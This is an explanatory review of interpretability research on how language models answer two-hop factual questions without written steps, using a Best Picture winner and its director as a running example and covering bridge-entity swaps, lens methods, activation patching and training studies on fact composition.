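The results also don't show what happens when a prompt gives the ceremony's number, such as "91st", which doesn't begin with 20 and has no year attached. If "91st" activated the features for 2018 or 2019, the model would be converting the number into a year before retrieving the film. That conversion would be the hidden extra hop that may have hurt Gemini 3 Pro on Greenblatt's ceremony questions. An easy test would be to trace the same Best Picture question twice, once with the number and once with the year.

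### No film question among the published graphs

None of these studies traced a question that goes from an award to a film to its director, and no published graph of one has been found. One may still exist, since Neuronpedia's users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 review, and some of them may well be about films. For now, any conclusions about film questions from circuit tracing have to be inferred from work on other subjects.

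State capitals are an easy case, so findings about them may not carry over to films. They form a short, fixed list that appears in many texts, and each state has exactly one. In SOCRATES, the best models of 2024 did far better on questions whose intermediate answer was a country than on those where it was a year. Films are far more numerous than states, and a small model has learned little about many of their directors. Researchers might have found far fewer clean two-step chains if they had started with obscure films.

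These studies are also limited by the size of their models. Apart from Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, none of the models has more than 8 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B gives Austin a probability of only 44 percent on one wording of the Dallas question, and Birardi and Paulo report 30 percent on another. The model would probably do worse when asked who directed the Best Picture winner at a given ceremony, so a researcher would first have to find ceremonies it answers correctly for. The resulting graphs would cover mostly famous ceremonies, where a shortcut is most likely.

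Newer circuit-tracing tools may give a clearer picture of the second hop. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)*, the research group OpenMOSS has added interpretable units for attention to the method, and Neuronpedia has redrawn the Dallas graph with them. Users can make such graphs for Qwen3 1.7B, and could use them to see why the last word of a film question attends to "Awards".

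## Swapping the intermediate entity to see whether the answer changes

If a model answers the running example by composition, replacing its representation of *Green Book* with one of *Parasite* should change its answer from Peter Farrelly to Bong Joon Ho. Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of replacement with Texas and California, but they needed a trained transcoder and had to label features by hand. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a way to make such a *bridge swap* with less work. They tried it on dozens of two-hop questions in three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The examples they discuss are about animals, countries, planets and composers, so applying their results to films needs some justification.

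### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the vector. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, in which each entry gives the change in one output number when one input number changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

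Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and over 1,000 short passages of ordinary text. The readout is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

This is the logit lens with one extra step, the multiplication by J_ℓ.

The averaging separates the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses that word on one prompt. On the film question, a small push towards *Green Book* might raise the score of "Peter", because the question asks for a director. Averaged over a thousand unrelated passages, that effect should mostly disappear, leaving a tendency to say "Green".

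On a question whose intermediate entity is Mars and whose answer is "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens showed fragments of words before layer 58, on a scale that numbers layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's actual depth. The tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final prediction, showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and mostly missed Mars. The Jacobian lens shows little that makes sense in the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it.

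### Exchanging a spider for an ant

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector at each layer, a direction that tends to make the model say that token sooner or later. To exchange a source word s for a target word t, the researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h, then h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Multiplying the state h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in h. The operation σ then swaps the two amounts. If h contained 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" (invented numbers), h_new would contain 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything in h outside these two directions stays the same.

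Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" at every token position, its top answer became "6".

The researchers repeated this swap on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the true intermediate entity with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top-ranked answer. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

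An exchange is gentler than the swaps described earlier, which amplified the new entity's features ten or twenty times. It adds only about as much of the new entity as the model already had of the old one, so it is less likely to overwhelm a shortcut that normally contributes much of the answer. The 70 percent is therefore more impressive than a similar figure from a strong amplification. Like the Texas swap, though, an exchange doesn't measure how much the bridge contributes to an unmodified answer.

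### Could the swap be carrying the answer?

The vector for "ant" might already contain a little of "6", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, with no second lookup. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If the bridge swap worked through an answer already in the vector, both swaps should work at the same depth. On successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. The model therefore used the bridge before it had computed the answer, at least on the questions where the swap worked.

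A second experiment also weakens this objection. The researchers took prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of" and applied the same vector swap, France for China, to all of them. The model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. A vector that carried only one answer could hardly produce all three. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. These prompts name the entity, so they test only the second hop. An equivalent test for films would swap *Green Book* for *Parasite* in questions about the director, the composer and the year of release, and check whether all three answers change to match.

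An arithmetic prompt showed successive steps most clearly. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top rank around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the result. *Layer-Order Inversion* did not always find this strict order for facts. I suspect the order is strict here partly because the model's training data probably doesn't include this particular sum.

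### How much of the bridge the lens captures

The lens finds directions that tend to make the model output a word, but a model could also represent the bridge in other directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each bridge, called a *probe*, without using the lens. For China, they averaged the model's internal states over many prompts that imply China in different ways and include different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the bridges.

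They split each probe into the best approximation they could make from 25 lens vectors and the remainder. The approximation accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. They then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop questions, exchanging one part at a time.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The raw lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
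| The lens part of the probes | 61% |
| The rest of the probes | 28% |
| The rest of the probes, with the bridge's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The smaller part of the representation had most of the effect. The 28 percent seems to arise because later layers work out the new bridge entity from the rest of the probe and write it back into the lens directions. Holding those directions fixed prevents this.

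Holding them fixed also keeps the original bridge in place, which favours the original answer. The 6 percent therefore shows that the rest of the probe rarely overrides an intact lens part, but it doesn't show that the rest would have no effect on its own. In the 61 percent condition, the lens part usually overrode the rest of the probe, which still carried the original bridge and made up 85 to 90 percent of the probe's variance.

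### Removing the readable words

In a broader test, the researchers found the ten lens vectors most strongly present at each position and removed the hidden state's components along them, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, to disrupt its reasoning without impairing its ability to produce words.

Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the 50 two-hop questions correctly without the deletion, and almost none when the deletion covered the widest band of layers. The deletion changed the predicted next word much less often on ordinary text. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a supplied passage. Performance on maths word problems fell considerably less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, which fits the idea that written steps replace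 work that the internal states would otherwise do.

The deletion result looks like strong evidence that two-hop answers depend on readable intermediates, but it's less specific than the swaps. The deletion removes ten words at a time, perhaps only one of which is the bridge. It also lowered the score on TriviaQA, a set of free-response trivia questions, to well below that of an undamaged Haiku 4.5. Many trivia questions need only one fact, so part of the collapse on two-hop questions may come from damage to recalling facts in general rather than to combining them.

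In a narrower test, the researchers deleted only the bridge entity's Jacobian lens vector. The model's predictions on multi-hop questions shifted about twice as much as when they deleted the equivalent logit lens or tuned lens vector, so the Jacobian lens finds directions closer to the ones the model computes with.

### What a failed swap may mean

Three in ten swaps failed in the two larger models, and nearly half failed in Haiku 4.5. Some of these failures may be due to shortcuts, but a swap can also fail for several other reasons.

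The bridge may be only faintly present in the directions that the lens reads. In the France and China experiment, the strength of the original entity's lens vector before the intervention was a good predictor of whether a swap would work. Countries had the strongest vectors, and 42 of 48 swaps worked. Number words had the weakest, and none of 48 swaps worked at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that don't line up with the words for them.

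Some swaps probably also fail only because they are too weak. When a swap in that experiment failed, the model usually kept its old answer, but the new answer had often moved up the ranking, and doubling the swap's strength brought it to the top in 25 more trials.

The model also has to know the second fact about the replacement entity, which is probably why Birardi and Paulo could rarely redirect a model to the capitals of Vermont or Alaska.

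Finally, a model may represent the bridge entity, such as *Green Book*, without using it to answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language for another in the model's internal representations. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the swap changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable from the model's representations in both cases, so the model seems to have represented the language's name both times but used it only to name the author.

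A failed swap is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless a researcher has ruled out other explanations. For the film question, the researcher would check that the lens shows the original film clearly, that the model can complete "The director of *Parasite* is", and that the model still answers Farrelly after a stronger swap. If all three hold, the model is most likely using a shortcut.

### Film titles and single tokens

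The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so titles of several tokens cause the same problem here as they did for the entity recall score. Swapping the first token of *The Artist* for that of *The Shape of Water* would replace "The" with itself. One-word titles can also cause problems. The vector for "Chicago" mostly represents the city, so a model that received it in place of *Green Book* might well answer about the city instead of the film. A title such as *Moonlight* or *Gladiator* would be a better choice, provided the model's tokenizer keeps it as one token.

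Gurnee and colleagues saw the same trouble with other long words. Where the bridge was photosynthesis, the lens could show only "phot". They tried to get round it with a *template lens*. For each word w in a list of about 12,700, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to w and stop just before it. They averaged the model's internal states at the ends of those passages and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

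where μ_w is the average for the word, μ the average over all the words' passages, Σ their covariance and λ a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts in which the model is about to say w from contexts in which it isn't. Researchers can use it just like a lens vector.

One question asks for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not. On a set of questions whose bridges were one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens got sharply worse at both reading and swapping the bridge as its length increased, while the template lens performed about the same at every length.

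Each template needs a few hundred runs of the model, which is manageable for the hundred or so Best Picture winners. The passages are a bigger concern. A text that leads naturally to the words "Green Book" will often mention Farrelly, Mahershala Ali or the Oscars, so the template could pick up some of the director as well as the film. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers. A swap of film templates would therefore need the depth comparison even more than the spider question did.

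### The same swap in smaller models

The three Claude models are large, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether small ones work the same way. An independent researcher has since fitted the lens to five small models, using a home computer and free cloud services. For each model, the researcher tried bridge swaps on whichever of 90 questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct out of 90 | Bridge readable | Swap changed the top answer |
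|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, no instruction training | 37 | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 |

The researcher set the thresholds in advance and concluded that neither size nor instruction training decides whether swaps work. The best result came from a model without instruction training, which is fair evidence that such training isn't decisive. The evidence about size is weaker because the counts are tiny and the two GPT-2 models date from 2019 while the Qwen3 models date from 2025, so they also differ in data, architecture and tokenizer.

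GPT-2's zeros may also have a mundane explanation. A model that gets 7 of 90 questions right probably doesn't know the second fact about most of the replacements, so its answer could hardly follow them. The smallest Qwen model is slight evidence against this, since it was no more accurate and still followed the swap three times out of eight. Either way, the bridge was readable in 13 of GPT-2's 22 correct answers, and swapping it changed none of them. This is a stronger version of the finding in *Hopping Too Late* that the bridge was often about as easy to decode from wrong answers as from right ones.

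### Models that carry a running state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the lens to Mamba models, which replace attention with a *recurrent state*, a running summary of the text that the model updates at every token. They fitted lenses to the residual stream and the recurrent state, and swapped the bridge in both at once. For comparison, they included Pythia, an ordinary transformer, and Nemotron 3.5, which mixes Mamba layers with attention.

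| Model | Correct before the swap, of 90 | New answer after the swap, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 19 | 5 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 20 | 6 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 25 | 7 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 27 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 15 |

These rates are far below the Claude figures, but they include questions that the models couldn't answer. In a separate version of the test, restricted to questions Mamba-2 had got right, 7 of 23 residual-stream swaps worked. For Pythia, none of 19 worked. Wang and Reid also report that 47 of 90 swaps worked for Qwen3.6 27B in their earlier work, which made the edit slightly differently. Larger and newer models generally do better, but they differ in too many other ways to say why.

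When the coordinate exchange failed, models mostly kept their original first token. Wang and Reid then tried a modified edit that always pushes towards the new entity, but models often responded with that entity's name instead of the fact requested. For example, when asked for a first name after the edit had replaced Einstein with Newton, a model should say "Isaac", not "Newton". The same edit worked very well for getting models to name a chosen word. On Nemotron, the word was among the top five candidates in all 621 trials.

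The equivalent error with films would be for the model to answer "Parasite" when a researcher swaps in *Parasite*. *Back Attention* found this error in Llama 2, and it limits how strongly a researcher can inject the new film. A stronger injection makes the film more available to the second lookup, but it also makes the film's title compete more strongly with the director's name as the answer.

The lens recovered the bridge more reliably from Mamba-2's recurrent state than from its residual stream. But when the researchers deleted the ten strongest lens directions from the recurrent state throughout the middle of the network, all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model apparently did not need the information there, so a good readout is not enough to show that a model uses the information.

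### Ignoring, relaying and recombining

Activation patching can also replace the bridge, by copying a whole internal state from one prompt (the donor) into another (the recipient). Suppose the recipient is the running example and the donor is the same sentence about the 92nd ceremony. If the answer changes to Bong Joon Ho, the model may have taken *Parasite* from the copied state and looked up its director, or the state may already have contained Bong's name and the model just passed it on. The changed answer doesn't show which happened.

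He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, solve this by choosing a donor for which the two possibilities would give different answers. AFGW, their small language model (6.9 million parameters), has separate modules that can exchange information only through one shared channel. One module reads records of who holds which object, and another reads records of where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs a message from the other module.

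In the recipient's records, Jeff holds the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor's records, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers run the model on the recipient's records but replace the message with the donor's. If the location module ignores the message, the answer is still the room. If the message contains the answer and the module relays it, the answer is the kitchen. If the message identifies Bill as the holder and the module looks him up in its own records, the answer is the hospital, which is correct only when the donor's holder is combined with the recipient's locations.

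He and Wu first tried the test on small networks they had built either to relay or to recombine. It was correct in all 4,096 cases. Four trained versions of AFGW answered 98 percent of new questions of this kind correctly, and cutting the channel lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points. After the transplant, they gave the recombined answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent without it.

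The researchers also tested how the message acts by keeping the transplanted message but restoring the location module's original memory queries, the signals it uses to pick out records. The model returned to its original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. So the message works by changing what the module looks up, which is a fairly pure form of composition.

He and Wu describe two models that differ only in their training data. One relays and the other recombines, but they have similar accuracy and respond similarly to cutting the channel and to an ordinary patch. The setting is very artificial because the facts are in the input, so the model never has to recall anything from training, and each module can read only its own records. In an ordinary language model, facts about films and facts about ceremonies sit in the same layers, and information can bypass any point where a researcher intervenes.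 He and Wu also applied the test to a known point of communication inside a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is encouraging, but still far from the open-ended recall that a film question needs.

### A film version of the test

The test is easy to adapt to films, though the example here is an illustration and not an experiment that He and Wu report. The recipient prompt asks for the director of the film that won Best Picture at the 91st Academy Awards. The donor prompt asks for the composer of the film that won at the 89th, which was *Moonlight*, directed by Barry Jenkins and scored by Nicholas Britell. A researcher copies the state at "Awards" from the donor into the recipient. If the copied state has no effect, the answer is Peter Farrelly. If it carries the donor's answer, the answer is Nicholas Britell. If it carries only the film, and the model still uses "director" from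 the recipient prompt, the answer is Barry Jenkins, which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

A real model could give at least two other revealing answers. One is Damien Chazelle, who won the directing award at the 89th ceremony for *La La Land*.

| Answer | What the model probably did |
|---|---|
| Peter Farrelly | Ignored the copied state |
| Nicholas Britell | Passed on the donor's answer |
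| Barry Jenkins | Combined the donor's film with its own question |
| Damien Chazelle | Took the ceremony from the donor and named its directing winner |
| Kris Bowers, who scored *Green Book* | Kept its own film and took "composer" from the donor |

Word order makes the answer "Nicholas Britell" harder to interpret. Because "composer" comes before the ceremony in the question, the donor's state at "Awards" may contain *Moonlight* and the fact that the question asks for a composer, but not yet Britell's name. The recipient could then look up the name itself rather than relay it from the donor. Starting both questions with the ceremony avoids this. In "At the 89th Academy Awards, the film that won Best Picture was scored by", the model reaches "Picture" before it reads "scored", so a state copied from there can't contain the answer to a question about the composer.

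An answer of Barry Jenkins would be the most interesting result, but the copied state could produce it without containing the film. It might hold only "89th", and the recipient's remaining layers could then find both the film and its director. Copying the state into progressively later layers would help to separate the two cases, since a state that holds only the ceremony should stop producing Jenkins sooner than one that already holds *Moonlight*. The model might also link the 89th ceremony to Jenkins without going through the film. He was not among the producers who received Best Picture, so that award does not link him to the ceremony as it might link Farrelly to the 91st, but he won for the screenplay that night and was nominated for directing. To rule out this shortcut, a researcher could keep the ceremony the same and swap only the films, using template vectors for *Green Book* and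 *Moonlight*. If the answer still changed to Jenkins, his connection with the 89th ceremony could not be the reason.

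## How training determines which facts a model can combine

A bridge swap can show that a trained model uses *Green Book* to find Peter Farrelly, but not why the model learned to do this for one film and not another. To find out why, researchers have to control the model's training data, usually by inventing the facts in it.

### Two invented facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* stays closer to ordinary language models than most such work, because its facts are English sentences and one of its models is GPT-4o. The researchers invented 693 chains that go from a person to a spouse to the spouse's birthplace. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on both facts in every chain, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop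 question, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then asked the models the two-hop question about the other 243 chains.

All four models recalled the single facts and could answer many of the new questions when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken at random from another question, so they had not made even partial progress.

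The order in which layers store facts can't be the whole explanation. If a model stored facts in random layers, the first fact would lie below the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50 percent. The model also failed when the researchers forced the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second. Their reward for a readable bridge entity, described earlier, made the bridge readable on the training questions but not on new ones, so that experiment can't show whether a readable bridge would have been enough.

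### Conditions under which facts did combine

Llama 3 8B answered two-hop questions about a couple more accurately when both facts appeared in the same training document. Separating the facts with a sentence or two about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference, but separating them with facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten lowered it to chance. The researchers suspect that a shared document lets the model learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. If so, putting both facts in one document was enough for the model to learn a shortcut.

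The model also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts among facts about ten other couples, so it didn't have to recall either one.

The most informative experiment combined invented facts with real ones. The researchers made 17 sets of facts linking fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They asked two-hop questions about the real things, for example who created Nadia's favourite language (Martin Odersky). Llama 3 8B recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and it immediately answered roughly 20 percent of the two-hop questions. No document could have linked Nadia to Odersky, so the model can't have answered by recalling a memorised link between them. It combined the facts in about a third of the cases where it probably knew both.

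### A film as an output and as an input

The researchers hypothesize that a model learns the bridge entity separately as an output and as an input. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the model to produce the word "Hay", while learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to start a lookup when "Hay" appears in the text. To answer a two-hop question without writing "Hay", the model must start the second lookup from the internal state that would produce the word, and learning the two facts separately doesn't train it to do this. Writing "Hay" first solves the problem because the word is then in the text, where it can start the lookup.

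Suppose a model is trained on one article that names *Green Book* as the Best Picture winner at the 91st Academy Awards and another that names Peter Farrelly as the film's director. The first article trains the model to produce the title, and the second trains it to produce the director's name from the title. The model's internal state at the word "Awards" may therefore be good for producing "Green Book" but useless for finding Farrelly.

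Some texts, such as a list of Farrelly's films, put the title after the director's name, so the model again learns to produce the title rather than start from it. Models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other, which is called the *reversal curse*. The mismatch may also be worse for films than for the invented people, because the researchers chose single-token names for those people. To produce *Green Book*, a state only has to favour "Green", whereas the model normally starts looking up the director after it has read the whole title.

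The hypothesis doesn't explain why the model sometimes answered the Scala questions correctly, since Scala also has to be an output and then an input. Perhaps Scala appeared in so many contexts during pretraining that the model already had a state suitable for both roles. The researchers don't explain the difference.

### What small models learn after memorising

Researchers can see more of the process when they train a small transformer from scratch. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) introduced the set-up that most later studies copy, an artificial world in which the model is trained on single facts and some two-hop questions that combine them. The model first memorised the training questions. It began to answer new ones only after much more training, a delay known as *grokking*. Its lower layers then found the bridge entity, and its upper layers used that entity to retrieve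 the answer. But the model could not combine facts that had appeared in training only on their own.

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on some facts that formed part of two-hop training questions (*practised* facts) and others that appeared only on their own (*isolated* facts). The models learned to combine two practised facts in new ways, and later to combine an isolated first fact with a practised second one. They never learned to use an isolated fact second, and practising a fact in the first position didn't make it usable in the second. When the researchers kept certain facts out of the second position in training questions, the model failed on exactly the questions that needed them there and did as well as before on the rest.

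The model also learned sooner to answer new questions whose second fact had been second in more training questions. Whether the bridge could be decoded mattered less, since the logit lens already recovered it from practised facts 92 percent of the time while the model was still memorising and could not answer new questions.

This pattern fits the Scala result. Nadia's favourite language was an isolated first fact, but a fact about Scala may well have been a second fact in Llama's pretraining text. The invented birthplaces had never been second facts, and the models failed completely in that case.

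### Why the second fact fails

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traced this failure to the upper layers. The study trained an 8-layer model on 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, of which 95 percent were practised, and on 273,600 two-hop questions. It also trained a looped version, which runs the same four layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model | Looped model, real facts |
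|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | near 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near 0% | 84% | 66% |

When the standard model reads a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into a word. The researchers checked this by blocking attention to the subject in the top three layers, which barely affected single facts but cut accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. On the film question, the lower layers would learn from "The director of *Green Book* is" how to find Farrelly, while the upper layers would learn only how to pass on his name. But the second lookup has to happen in the upper layers.

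Their measurements also support the hypothesis about outputs and inputs. They compared the model's layer-5 state for an inferred bridge entity with its state just after reading the same entity as a word. The cosine similarity was about zero in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. Sharing layers pushes the network to represent an inferred film much like one it has read about.

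Without using any new two-hop examples, the researchers trained the upper layers on isolated facts presented as internal states instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on questions that needed those facts for the second hop. This may explain why storing facts in the right order didn't help Llama 3 8B. Its middle layers learned each birthplace from the spouse's name in the text, not from the internal state the model would have after inferring the spouse.

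The looped results are promising but not settled. The column for real facts comes from Wikidata5M, a collection of facts with matching text. It covers only a densely connected part of that collection, centred on 100 well-linked people. An appendix also reports only about 60 percent, not 84, for two isolated facts in the artificial data.

### Practice and invented biographies

Karmim and colleagues asked whether extra pretraining text could teach models to combine facts in ordinary language. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, a friend and an enemy. Half of the people, the *exposed* group, also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as where someone's friend was born. The other half appeared only in plain biographies and had friends and enemies only from their own half. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters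 of the exposed people and tested the models on everyone else.

Without the extra text, a GPT-2 model that recalled 97 percent of single facts got about 1 percent of two-hop questions right, and models with up to 774 million parameters did no better. The table gives the two-hop accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 after training on different kinds of extra text.

| Extra text about exposed people | Exposed | Never exposed |
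|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 54% | 1% |
| Database entries that leave the friend unnamed | 71% | 1% |
| All of these, plus entries that name the friend | 76% | 1% |

The sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" teaches the model where Delia was born. Without her name, the sentence links Marcus's friend directly to Ashford. Articles about the Oscars usually name the film, as in "*Green Book*, directed by Peter Farrelly, won Best Picture". If the result for friends carries over to films, such articles would teach a model little about combining the ceremony with the director.

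Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must be exposed to combined facts in pretraining to be capable of composition. However, the 76 percent may not measure composition. The extra text covered all the exposed people, including those in the test, so the model may have read many of the combined facts and repeated them. The researchers suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable procedure. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 percent, which is consistent with that. The other group's failure is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show which fact caused the failure, because neither fact had ever been part of a combination.

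### Does a fact need practice?

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found an exception to the rule that a model must practice using a fact as the second half of a two-hop question before it can combine that fact with others. They trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model on a smaller artificial world with 200 entities and 20 relations. Besides the usual training data, the model read each individual fact in a second form, where a meaningless placeholder token moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second half of a question. The model then learned to combine isolated facts too, and its accuracy on those questions rose from near zero to 100%.

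The model needed this second form for both kinds of fact. When only the isolated facts had it, the method failed. When only some isolated facts had it, accuracy improved only partly. Without any two-hop questions in training, the model couldn't combine even the facts it would otherwise have practised combining. The researchers think the shared form lets the model treat isolated facts like those it has practised combining.

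Their result and the looped model both suggest that exposure isn't strictly required. To combine a new fact with others, an ordinary transformer seems to need training on that fact in a form the second lookup can use, along with practice at combining other facts. Practice at combining the new fact itself is one way to provide that form. But Venuto and Venuto gave every relation a fixed position, which English doesn't do, and they caution that the trick may not transfer directly to natural text.

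### How many questions it takes

Even for practised facts, a model needs many examples. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* trained small GPT-2 models on two artificial worlds and increased the number of training questions until the model answered more than 80 percent of new ones correctly. The table gives the smallest number tried that worked. For two hops, these are the starting amounts, so fewer might have been enough.

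| Hops | 250 entities, 10 relations | 500 entities, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

In the larger world, the four-hop figure is an eighth of all possible four-hop questions. The model also improved abruptly. With half as many four-hop questions, it got only 6.3 percent right. Training on easier questions before harder ones greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but that amount still grew with each hop.

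The model needed so many examples to learn four-hop questions mostly because relations could be combined in so many ways. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned these questions from 20,000 examples instead of 2 million. A model might therefore need far fewer examples to learn a combination that appears often in text, such as "the director of the Best Picture winner", than to learn to chain any two facts about films.

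This study's two-hop results are more consistent with the work on practised facts than they first appear. In the larger world, the 20,000 two-hop questions used each second-hop fact about ten times on average. The model's near-perfect score on new questions therefore shows that it could combine practised facts in new ways, but not whether it could combine isolated ones.

The ratio of two-hop questions to single facts also matters. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, earlier experiments found that grokking began only when this ratio exceeded about 5.4 to 1. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the ratio for the 450 demonstrated chains was 0.5 to 1, which the researchers list as a limitation. A higher ratio might not have helped, since models trained well above the threshold still can't use isolated facts for the second hop.

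### Do the results carry over to real facts?

Fine-tuning might store invented facts differently from facts a model learns in pretraining. The work on biographies reduces this worry, because Karmim and colleagues put all the invented facts into pretraining and their models still failed. The reversal curse also occurs with both pretraining and fine-tuning. Ordinary transformers therefore probably have real difficulty with facts they have learned in isolation.

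Facts about real films may not be isolated in this sense. Pretraining text mentions a well-known film thousands of times, as the subject of some sentences and the object of others, and sometimes only by description, so it may provide the practice that the invented facts lacked. The 13 two-hop answers that Yang and colleagues found in OLMo 7B, and Greenblatt's scores on questions such as the one about curium, suggest that pretraining lets models combine some facts, but neither result shows how many.

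*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* also tested 19 commercial and open models on real questions from the dataset of Biran and colleagues. Many of the models got every question wrong in most categories when they had to answer immediately, even though the researchers counted only questions whose separate facts the models knew. We would expect this if training gave models practice at combining only some kinds of fact, although shortcuts could also make a few categories easy.

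Long documents often contain both facts, but Karmim and colleagues say their set-up can't show whether seeing the two together can replace explicit combinations. The experiment with couples suggests that it can raise accuracy, perhaps only by creating shortcuts. The small models used to study practice at combining facts had far less to learn than a commercial model and trained on it for much longer, so their thresholds and the order in which they learned things are poor guides to GPT-4o.

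### What this predicts for famous and obscure films

Among films whose director and prize a model can both recall, it should answer more two-hop questions about famous films than obscure ones, and learn to answer them earlier in training. This is a prediction, because the studies described here don't compare the two groups. Writers often describe a famous film without its title when they mention another fact about it, as in "the director of that year's Best Picture winner". Such phrases train the model to recall the director as the second of two facts. Obscure films mostly appear under their own titles, so the model gets less of this training.

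The small models could combine a first fact they had seen only in isolation with a second fact they had seen used in combinations, but not the reverse. A model should therefore be better at naming the director of a famous film that won a little-known prize than the director of a little-known film that won a famous prize. For example, a model could know that *Cavalcade* won the equivalent of Best Picture at the 6th Academy Awards and that Frank Lloyd directed it, yet fail to name Lloyd when asked who directed that year's winner.

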